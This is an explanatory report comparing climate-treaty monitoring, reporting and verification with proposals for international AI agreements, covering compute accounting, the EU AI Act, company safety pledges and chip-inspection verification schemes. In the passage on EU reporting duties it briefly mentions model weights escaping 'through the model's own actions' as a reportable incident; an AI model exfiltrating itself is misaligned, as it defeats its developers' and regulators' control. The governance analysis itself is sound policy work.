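# Climate-style monitoring, reporting and verification as a model for AI agreements

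## How the climate treaties check what countries report

Monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) means measuring an activity, reporting it in an agreed form and having someone else check the report. UN climate texts usually call the first step "measurement". The UN climate treaties have used MRV since the 1990s, and almost every government takes part in some of it. People who want international agreements on artificial intelligence look to it because it is the largest working case of rival states regularly reporting on something central to their economies without unannounced visits from foreign inspectors.

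*Measurement, Reporting and Verification in a Post-2012 Climate Agreement* (Breidenich and Bodansky, 2009) distinguishes the three terms. Measurement means describing something in a standard unit. Reporting is useful to the extent that outsiders can compare reports. Verification is an independent check on whether the information is accurate. In its pure form, it is a technical task, separate from the legal decision about whether a country has broken an obligation. Environmental treaties nearly always require reports but seldom provide for checking them. Even the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, usually considered a great success, has no regular process for verifying national figures. The expert review under the climate treaties is therefore unusual among environmental treaties, though it may look mild compared with arms control verification.

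### How a country counts its emissions

Nobody puts a meter on a country. A greenhouse gas inventory, the yearly account of a country's emissions, is mostly arithmetic. Officials take statistics on some activity, such as fuel burned or cattle kept (the "activity data"), and multiply them by an emission factor, the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

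Suppose that a country's power stations burn 10,000 terajoules' worth of ordinary bituminous coal in a year, a little under 400,000 tonnes of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, also writes the guidelines for inventories. Its 2006 guidelines give a default factor for this coal of 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, so:

10,000 TJ × 94.6 t CO2/TJ = 946,000 t CO2

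The factor is based on the carbon content of the coal, about 25.8 tonnes per terajoule for this kind. Each tonne of carbon, fully burned, becomes 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the ratio of the two molecular weights. If the stations had burned lignite, a poorer coal with a default factor of 101, the inventory figure for the same energy would have been 1,010,000 tonnes. Figures for other gases are multiplied again to put them on a common scale, so under the Paris rules a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

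The IPCC sorts the methods into three tiers. The coal calculation above is Tier 1, which multiplies national statistics by a default factor. In Tier 2, the country replaces the default with its own factor, for instance from laboratory analysis of the coal its power stations buy. Tier 3 covers detailed models and measurements at individual plants, including sensors in chimneys. The guidelines call for the higher tiers on "key categories", the largest sources that together make up 95 per cent of the total. Tier 1 works well enough for coal, whose carbon content varies little, but much less well for soils or landfills.

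Reviewers receive a calculation with its inputs, so an outsider can redo it, question the choice of emission factor and compare the fuel figures with international energy statistics, although those statistics also come largely from governments.

### Reports first, then targets with penalties

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. Its secretariat in Bonn is also called the UNFCCC. Under the Convention, all countries agreed to report on their emissions and policies. Developed countries came to file inventories every year and undergo in-depth review by outside experts, while developing countries reported less often, in less detail and without comparable review. The Convention set no binding limit for any individual country, so reviewers had little to compare a report with.

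The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in force from 2005, set emissions limits for developed countries only. Each had a fixed allowance for the years 2008 to 2012, in most cases a percentage of what it had emitted in 1990. Reviews became stricter because a country's inventory now determined whether it had kept within its allowance. Expert review teams examined the inventories every year. If a figure was missing or departed from the IPCC's methods, the team first asked the country to fix it. If the country did not, the team could recommend its own adjusted figure, deliberately set so as not to favour the country. A team could also refer a "question of implementation" to a compliance committee.

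That committee had a facilitative branch, for advice and help, and an enforcement branch of ten members. The enforcement branch could impose the following:

- A country that exceeded its allowance had to make up the excess in the next period with 30 per cent added. An overshoot of 10 million tonnes would have cost it 13 million tonnes of its next allowance.
- The same country had to submit a plan for getting back into compliance, and lost the right to sell emission allowances.
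- A country that broke the inventory and reporting rules could lose access to the Protocol's carbon markets until it had put matters right.

On paper, the Kyoto Protocol had all the parts of a complete enforcement system: a common unit, binding targets, reviewers who could correct a country's accounts, and a body that could declare a breach and impose penalties. The penalties did not include fines or trade sanctions, and their effect in practice is open to question. The system also covered only a minority of the world's emitters. The United States never ratified the Protocol, and China, as a developing country, had no target under it.

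### The quarrel at Copenhagen

By the late 2000s China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter, and the negotiators of a successor to Kyoto had to decide what kind of scrutiny China would face. The Bali Action Plan of 2007, which opened those talks, was ambiguous about this. It referred to developing countries taking mitigation actions, supported by technology, money and training, "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner". The last phrase could apply to the actions, the support, or both. Breidenich and Bodansky, writing eight months before the Copenhagen conference, took it to cover both. Many developing countries responded that they should verify their voluntary actions themselves, at home.

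At Copenhagen in December 2009, the main dispute between the United States and China was over American demands that outsiders be able to check pledges like China's. China had announced that it would cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020. The US Senate had been on record since 1997 against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, and a Chinese promise that nobody could examine would have persuaded few senators. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, offered American help in raising 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance, on condition of transparency from the large developing economies. China argued that the target was its own, that it was paying for it, and that foreign verification would infringe its sovereignty.

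On the last day of the 2009 Copenhagen summit, Barack Obama settled the wording with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Developing countries' climate actions would face international verification only if they received foreign funding. Countries would verify their other actions themselves and report on them every two years, with "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. This phrase gave the Americans a form of outside scrutiny without the word "verification", which the Chinese wanted to avoid. A year later, at Cancún, governments turned it into a procedure for developing countries, which they described as "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". Developed countries kept a stricter process that was meant to be "rigorous, robust and transparent".

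The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines voluntary targets with compulsory reporting for all countries. New Zealand proposed this combination during the negotiations, in which the European Union wanted binding targets and the United States wanted each country to choose its own. South Africa's negotiators warned that transparency could not replace legal force. Article 13 of the Agreement sets up the enhanced transparency framework, a single system of reporting and review for all parties. It requires the system to work in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty", without placing an undue burden on any party.

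The Cancún wording protected developing countries from a kind of review that developed countries already accepted. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement applies the same wording to developed countries such as Germany and Japan as well. The Paris rules are stricter for China, India and Brazil, which must now submit a report that used to be optional and answer questions about it. The rules are looser in several respects for countries that had targets under Kyoto, because the targets are no longer binding and the review is gentler.

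### One turn of the Paris cycle

The cycle begins with a nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate target and plan that each country sets for itself. Each country also chooses the form of its target. Developed countries mostly promise an absolute cut in emissions from a past year's level. Others promise a cut in emissions per unit of economic output, a cut relative to a forecast of emissions without the plan, or a quantity of renewable power. Every later step measures a country against the target it chose.

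Countries file a biennial transparency report. *Transparency Outlook* (Icmeli, 2026), a presentation by a member of the UNFCCC secretariat, sets out which parts are obligatory. All parties must include a greenhouse gas inventory and an account of progress towards their nationally determined contribution (NDC), both in common tables. Developed countries must also report the financial and other support they have given. Parties "should" cover adaptation to climate change, and developing countries "should" cover the support they need and have received. A developing country that lacks the capacity to meet a requirement may use set "flexibilities", such as reporting three gases instead of seven or applying an 85 per cent threshold for key categories. It must name the constraint and estimate when it will overcome it. The least developed countries and small island states file at their discretion.

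The report then goes through a technical expert review. The secretariat assembles a team of experts from other countries, who check whether the report follows the rules, consider the country's progress towards its NDC, question the government and publish their findings. In the fullest version, the team visits the country. More often, its members meet in one place to review several countries' reports, which is called a centralized review, or work from their own desks. A developing country may choose a centralized review instead of a visit. There is also a simplified check for inventories alone. The team makes a "recommendation" where the report falls short of a compulsory rule and an "encouragement" where it falls short of an optional one.

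The rules explicitly bar these experts from making political judgements. They also may not assess whether the NDC, the country's policies or its support to other countries is adequate, or whether the indicators it has picked to track itself are good ones. If a developing country invokes a flexibility, they may not ask whether it needs it. So a team may find that a country has used an outdated emission factor for its coal, or that its emissions are running above the path to its own target, but it may not write that the target was trivially easy to meet.

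The third step is called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Other governments submit written questions online, and the country then presents its report at a UN session and takes more questions. *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* (Cogswell, 2026) describes the exchanges as non-confrontational but with some substance. In June 2026, for example, other parties asked the United Kingdom how it would deliver the emissions reductions it still needed to reach its targets.

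All of this feeds into the global stocktake, which every five years adds up countries' efforts and compares the total with the Agreement's temperature goals. The stocktake does not grade individual countries. Its results are supposed to inform the next round of NDCs, and this is the only way the cycle is meant to make targets more ambitious. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023, and the second began on 18 November 2026 (Roychowdhury 2026, *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31*).

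Article 15 of the Agreement sets up a twelve-member compliance committee that is weaker than Kyoto's enforcement branch and must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative if a party has no NDC on file, fails to submit a mandatory report, does not take part in the multilateral questioning, or (for developed countries) omits the required notice of future climate finance. With the party's consent, it can also examine significant and persistent departures from the reporting rules. It can then talk with the government, direct it to funding or technical help, recommend an action plan, or publish a finding that the document is missing, but it cannot impose a penalty. It may not consider the contents of a target or report in cases it opens on its own initiative, and in cases that need a party's consent it may consider only whether the report follows the rules.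 The committee therefore cannot open a case against a country that reports on time but misses its target by half.

### The system in late 2026

First reports were due by the end of 2024. By 5 June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), 91 developing countries had submitted theirs, including 27 least developed countries and small island states that were not required to. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text of 19 November, gives the newest totals of 140 first reports, 112 completed expert reviews, and 80 parties that had gone through multilateral questioning. The Agreement has nearly 200 parties, so more than a quarter had not reported almost two years after the deadline, though many of those were exempt.

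The public questioning started slowly, with three countries presenting at the first session, in June 2025, and nine at the second, but 37 presented at the third, in June 2026. UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) counts 148 questions from 25 parties at that session, about half of them on climate policies and NDCs. That is an average of four questions per presenting country, which is light scrutiny. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* (October 2026) calls the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive, but finds that governments and civil society have paid far less attention to the public stage than its designers envisioned.

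China was among the countries that presented in June. The United States, which had pressed hardest for outside scrutiny in 2009, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. The secretariat's table of second reports does not list it.

Simon Stiell, the head of the UNFCCC secretariat, said in November that the first 137 reports showed 61 countries, with about 66 per cent of the world's 2020 emissions, making progress towards their targets. According to PINA's *Climate transparency shows progress but global action falls short* (2026), he added that this was nowhere near enough. The count is based on targets and indicators that the countries chose themselves.

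For poorer countries, the main difficulty is staff. More than 20 governments told the secretariat that they depend on a handful of trained people, and more than 20 said they rely heavily on foreign consultants for work such as compiling the emissions inventory. Funding tends to come project by project, so a team may break up once it has submitted its report. Small island states complained that the reporting tools were built for larger emitters.

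Second reports are due by 31 December 2026 (UNFCCC, *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*). Colombia, Türkiye and Kazakhstan had filed theirs by mid-November. The November draft would have invited all parties to submit on time, but it was part of the "Antalya pact", the general political decision of the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye, which failed. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours because its text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. The dispute was not about transparency, and neither they nor Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, list any change to the reporting rules among what the conference adopted. Those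 rules are due for review by 2028.

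## The case for climate-style reporting in AI agreements

Negotiators deliberately made the Paris system lenient, and people who recommend it for AI mostly see this as a strength. An agreement on advanced AI is worth little without the United States and China, and neither is likely to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Yet China, which refused foreign verification of its climate target at Copenhagen, now reports and answers questions under the Paris rules. On this view, an AI treaty should likewise begin with terms that rivals will accept. Each state would set its own commitments, all would report in a common format, and a review would take place every few years. Stricter terms could follow once governments have data, trained staff and some experience of how candid the others are.

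Much of this argument rests on letting states set their own commitments. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (2025) contrasts Kyoto's jointly negotiated targets, which probably put off large emitters such as the United States, with the Paris Agreement's self-set targets, which helped bring in more than 190 parties. The article also acknowledges that states can promise too little or more than they can deliver, and that governments with poor records have reason not to criticise others. It adds that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on carbon.

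### Loose duties first, protocols later

A framework convention is the legal form for this gradual approach. States accept loosely worded duties and set up a standing body, then work out the details in later treaties called protocols. The UN climate convention is one example, and the Kyoto Protocol was its first protocol. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) consider whether AI should have a framework convention too. They think that without one, two rival regimes could emerge. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety in terms that protect their lead, while China and much of the Global South agree on sharing the benefits of AI and on stricter limits. Both camps could join a vaguely worded convention, and a protocol on safety and model evaluation could follow. Vague wording also helps because nobody knows quite what future systems will be able to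 do. Multilateral treaties are very hard to amend, so a detailed one written in a hurry could lock in the wrong rules for decades.

The obvious objection is that climate agreements took a long time. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol came into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) counts 21 annual climate conferences before governments reached the Paris Agreement, and concludes that AI negotiators should start on binding terms at once, before scientists agree about the risks.

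Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid version of the climate convention, with precise duties wherever states already agree, possibly including a ban on developing certain highly dangerous systems. The convention would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and would reserve some market access or AI benefits for countries that comply. They want an international institution to be able to verify compliance from the start. If that proves politically impossible, they would accept a basic system that the parties' regular conference could strengthen without a new treaty. They note that the ozone treaties moved much faster than the climate ones, with less than three years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. This precedent is only partly encouraging. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting substances, just as a few now build the most advanced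 AI, but the chemical companies could develop substitutes to sell.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, sketches a safety protocol that might follow such a convention. It would sort AI systems into four tiers of risk. States could treat the lowest tier as they liked, and developers of second-tier systems would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the third tier, and nobody could build those in the fourth until adequate safeguards existed. An agency would set standards and monitor both governments and companies. The treaty form is borrowed from climate law, among other fields, but the monitoring is meant to be enforceable, and states would have to "fully cooperate" with verification.

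The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format that the parties' conference decides. This is the beginning of a climate-style routine, but the reports concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention creates no duties specific to general-purpose models, and Villalobos and Maas criticise its exceptions for private companies and national security.

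### Proposals that name Paris or the carbon market

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, makes the most explicit use of the analogy in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Palacio, 2026). She takes voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates and broad participation from the climate treaty, and from nuclear non-proliferation the lesson that testing, limits and verification have to make up for a lack of trust between states. Her agreement would define frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones), require incident reports, set shared evaluation standards and provide for independent testing of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would keep the rules up to date, and political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments, a power that no body under the Paris Agreement has. Palacio specifies several subjects for reporting and a regular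 review of the rules, but does not say who would file the reports, how often, or who would examine them.

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) starts from the European Union's emissions trading system, in which companies must hold a permit for each tonne they emit and may trade permits under a shrinking cap. It proposes capping the computing power available for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits counted in units of computation. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and their findings would set a multiplier on the number of permits that developer needs. Christoph gives no figures, but suppose a run takes 3×10^25 operations. With a multiplier of 0.8 for good safeguards, the developer would need permits for 2.4×10^25 operations. With a multiplier of 1.5, it would need permits for 4.5×10^25, nearly twice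 as many, so safety work would save it money.

Under Christoph's proposal, regulators would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties, and the auction of permits could pay for auditors in poorer countries. This is closer to the European carbon market than to the Paris Agreement. That market is based on binding law, with yearly company reports, accredited verifiers and a fine for each missing permit, so the proposal assumes an authority that can make developers buy permits. Christoph concedes that computation is not itself a harm, and that developers might split a large run into pieces to stay under a threshold.

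Other writers invoke the climate regime more loosely. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* recommends voluntary commitments, peer accountability, phased implementation and technical help for developing countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists climate agreements with arms control as fields where verification has been central, although the two verify in very different ways. Proposals often borrow from the IPCC, which does not review countries' reports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws mainly on the IPCC's scientific role, as do several proposals surveyed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). This part of the climate model already has a counterpart in AI, because the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific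 Panel on AI in August 2025.

The most detailed plans for reporting come from people who do not present them as a Paris Agreement for AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a Global Compute Registry. Owners of large computing clusters in member states would report each cluster's location and capacity, any change of ownership, and who used it and for what. The registry would publish a yearly account of the world's computing power and a projection of its growth.

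*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims for a ban on the largest training runs, but it includes an earlier stage that resembles climate reporting. The United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential systems, leaving out algorithms and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). They would also give notice of large training runs, and other countries could later join using standard formats. So even some supporters of strict limits see reporting as a useful first step, though they disagree with the Paris camp about how long it can be the only step.

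### An inventory of computation

Every climate inventory needs a unit. The usual candidate for AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Whether this number tracks danger is a separate question. Its attraction for a reporting system is that developers can calculate it in two ways from different records, and the first closely resembles the inventory formula of activity data times emission factor:

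training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

The activity is chip-time. The "emission factor" is the number of operations that a chip performs per second, meaning its peak speed multiplied by the share of that peak it reaches in practice. Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation:

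10^4 × 7.776×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1×10^25 FLOP

The second method ignores the hardware and starts from the model. A language model has parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when training corrects it, six in all. If the same run trained a model of 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then:

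6 × 5×10^11 × 10^13 = 3×10^25 FLOP

The two formulas give answers that differ by less than 4 per cent. The IPCC guidelines include a similar cross-check for national inventories, in which countries compare emissions added up by sector with a figure calculated from the nation's whole fuel supply. The second formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the calculation has to count only the active ones.

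Two bodies have written rules for these estimates. One is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other is the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) both accept either method and count every operation equally, however precise the numbers in it. They differ in other respects:

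| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted error | Approximations that together change the total by less than 5% | Overall estimate accurate to within 30% |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excludes | Excludes |
| Abandoned work | Excludes discarded versions and branches | Excludes exploratory research and failed data experiments |
| Training data that a model generated | No rule | Counts the cost of generating it, including rejected samples, unless the data are public |
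| A "parent" model whose outputs train a smaller one | No rule | Excludes the parent's own training |

The Forum's 5 per cent error margin covers small terms that a developer may drop from the formula, while the Commission's 30 per cent covers the whole estimate, which a developer may have to make before training ends. In the example above, the Commission's margin allows a true figure anywhere from about 2.2 to 4.0×10^25 FLOP. That hardly matters, because the whole range is far above the Act's threshold of 10^25. But a developer that estimates 0.9×10^25 could be over the threshold, since the true figure could be as high as 1.17×10^25.

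Which computation is counted can matter as much as the margin. Suppose that a tenth of the training text in the example, 10^12 tokens, came from another model of the same size, and that the developer kept only one generated sample in ten. The other model then had to generate 10^13 tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, which took 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, this computation counts and raises the total from 3×10^25 to 4×10^25 FLOP. The Forum has no rule on model-generated training data. Climate negotiators likewise had to decide which gases and sources to count before totals could be compared.

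A reviewer could redo either calculation, as reviewers of inventories do, but nearly all the inputs come from the developer. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation for two models. Christoph notes that cloud companies already log and bill use by the chip-hour, which would give reviewers a second record when a developer rents its chips. If a developer owns its data centres, no outside supplier keeps such a record, and checking the developer's figures would require access to the chips themselves.

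### What the law makes developers report

The European Union has the most developed reporting duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will reach it. The EU's AI Act then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, which on the Commission's reading include theft of the model's parameters or their escape through the model's own actions. It must also keep records of the computing resources and energy it used and hand them over on request. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act.

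Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order their withdrawal from the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office's day-to-day practice still resembles the facilitative climate reviews. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

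Capacity is a problem here too. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass a threshold set in 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Information also flows one way, from developers to the Commission, which keeps trade secrets confidential, whereas a party to the Paris Agreement publishes its inventory for every other government to read.

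The United States no longer has a federal reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total capacity. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this reporting quarterly, but it had not made the rule final when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A later president can easily revoke a reporting system that rests on an executive order, which is one argument for putting it in a treaty, although the United States has also left the Paris Agreement twice.

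US states have filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws use the compute figure to decide who must report, but neither creates anything like a running inventory of training compute.

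### Companies' pledges and their reviewers

Private companies build most frontier models, so their promises are AI's closest equivalent to nationally determined contributions. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. As under the Paris Agreement, each participant promises to have a target but chooses its own. Climate targets, however, refer to tonnes of carbon dioxide or to a quantity that reviewers can relate to tonnes. Companies' thresholds for "intolerable" risk from biological weapons have no common unit, so nobody can add them together for a global stocktake.

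The Hiroshima process, run by the G7 group of rich democracies, comes closer to a common reporting format. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct with eleven commitments in October 2023, and how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer the same questionnaire about their conduct under the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. A court could also consult these answers if a company ever has to show that it took due care, so even a voluntary report may carry some legal weight. The framework has no equivalent of the expert review under the Paris Agreement.

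Two companies have since given outside assessors internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's ("An update on independent evaluators"). It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire ("Our first phase of embedded assessments"). These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

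Anthropic and OpenAI gave their assessors much more access than reviewers get in a Paris Agreement expert review, even one that includes a visit to the country. But the climate reviews are more independent, because the UN secretariat picks the reviewers and every party that files a full report gets a review. The two companies chose their assessors and negotiated the terms, and their competitors are not obliged to do the same.

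Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" among states, covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The prime minister's office announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in a statement entitled "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI".

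## The case for verification that assumes states may cheat

Nearly all the reports described so far come from the party under scrutiny. Supporters of adversarial verification, meaning checks designed to detect hidden breaches, think that an agreement to limit advanced AI cannot rest on such reports. A government that expects AI to decide military or economic power will accept a limit only if its rivals keep to it too. If it stops and a rival carries on in secret, it ends up worse off than with no agreement. Each side therefore has a reason to hide a training run and knows that the other does too, so each can trust the other's reports only to the extent that false ones are likely to be caught.

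*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that the benefits of breaking an agreement go mainly to the developer, while the risks fall on everyone. A government that thinks the risks are fairly low may race ahead even if it would prefer that everyone stop. The paper's verification mechanisms are designed for use against states that would spend billions of dollars on evading them.

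Catching a breach is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance would take less and less time. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but two years later it would need fewer than six. Until about month 19 in the example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than either side gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost month 32, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the exact months mean little, but the results show why those who assume states may cheat care so much about making checks cheap and fast.

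### Shavit's design

Much of the later technical work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla was a 2022 language model). The paper's stated precedents are the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its inspections of nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the START treaties, under which Russia let Americans make random inspections of its missiles. The climate regime is not among them. Shavit chose the nuclear comparison because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Inspectors therefore have to find out how the owner used the chips.

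In Shavit's design, a company or state (the Prover) trains AI models and wants to show that it has kept the rules, and a government or international body (the Verifier) checks whether it has. Shavit assumes that the Prover will break the rules if it can still appear compliant, and that it may have government hackers to help it. The rules could cap training compute, forbid certain training data or limit a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

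The first part of the design is on the chip. Developers split a large model across many chips, so each chip holds some of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would save a "weight snapshot", a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. The chip would also compute a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The Prover would keep the snapshot, but the hash would stay on the chip or go to a server that the Verifier trusts, so the Prover could not later substitute other weights.

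An inspector can learn very little from part of one model's weights, so the Prover must also keep a "training transcript" of every run, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the full weights saved at intervals. For each snapshot an inspector finds, the Prover must produce a transcript of the training that led to it. The Verifier then repeats a few short stretches of the training from the recorded weights and checks that each stretch ends very close to the next recorded weights. If the transcript is genuine, it also shows how much computation the run took and what data it used.

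None of this would expose a Prover with secret chips. Countries that make chips would therefore track each new chip from the factory to its buyer and record its owner in a directory. Shavit thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, match the serial numbers, read the logs and look for signs of tampering. An owner that did not want foreigners in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

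The snapshots correspond to measurement, the transcripts to reporting, and the inspections and repeated training to verification. But a climate reviewer starts with figures that a government has chosen to submit, while Shavit's inspector picks a chip and demands an explanation for what is on it. The directory also has only a rough counterpart in climate reporting, the international energy statistics that reviewers compare with a country's fuel figures.

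### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier does not need to see every chip. It needs to find one chip that took part in the forbidden run and still holds a snapshot from it. Shavit's formula gives the number of inspections this takes. Writing q for the chance that a single inspection finds such a chip:

q = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (T_m / T)

The symbols are:

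- s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p, the probability of detection that the Verifier wants
- H, the size of run to detect, in FLOP
- a, the number of operations one chip can perform in a day
- C, the number of chips the Prover owns
- T, the length of the run in days
- T_m, the length of a monitoring period in days, which is also the longest delay between the end of a run and its detection
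- f, the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day

To finish the run in T days, the Prover needs at least H/(a × T) chips. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip was one of them. The second factor in q is the chance that this chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period. The formula for s takes the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that they all miss to 1 − p, and divides it by the number of monitoring periods in the run.

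Shavit's example treats the whole world as one Prover with 10^7 chips, more than five times the stock of 2022. Each chip performs 3×10^15 operations per second, three times the speed of Nvidia's H100, or about 2.6×10^20 a day. The Verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP (more exactly, 9.9×10^24) within 30 days of its end. Such a run would occupy about 1,273 chips for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, then:

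q = (1,273 / 10,000,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.000121

s = log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.000121) ≈ 19,030 chips every 30 days

19,030 × 365/30 ≈ 232,000 chips a year

Shavit assumes one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the job would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The guarantee is a little weaker than it looks. A snapshot from before the run passed the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the Prover might have stopped there, so the calculation covers only runs of at least twice H. Detection may also come a month after the run has ended, when the Prover could already have copied the model elsewhere. To step in earlier, a Verifier has to lower H and inspect more chips. But Shavit shows that using fewer chips for longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent.

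When q is this small, the number of inspections doesn't depend on the length of the run. It rises in proportion to the world's total computing capacity and falls in proportion to the size of the run in FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about twice Shavit's figure. If those chips are as fast as the ones in the example, the Verifier needs about 468,000 inspections a year and 468 inspectors. If the estimate is in H100 equivalents, the world has less capacity than Shavit assumed, and 156 inspectors are enough. For runs of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, the Verifier needs only 15 to 46 inspectors. That number would double every time the world's capacity doubled, unless governments also raised the threshold.

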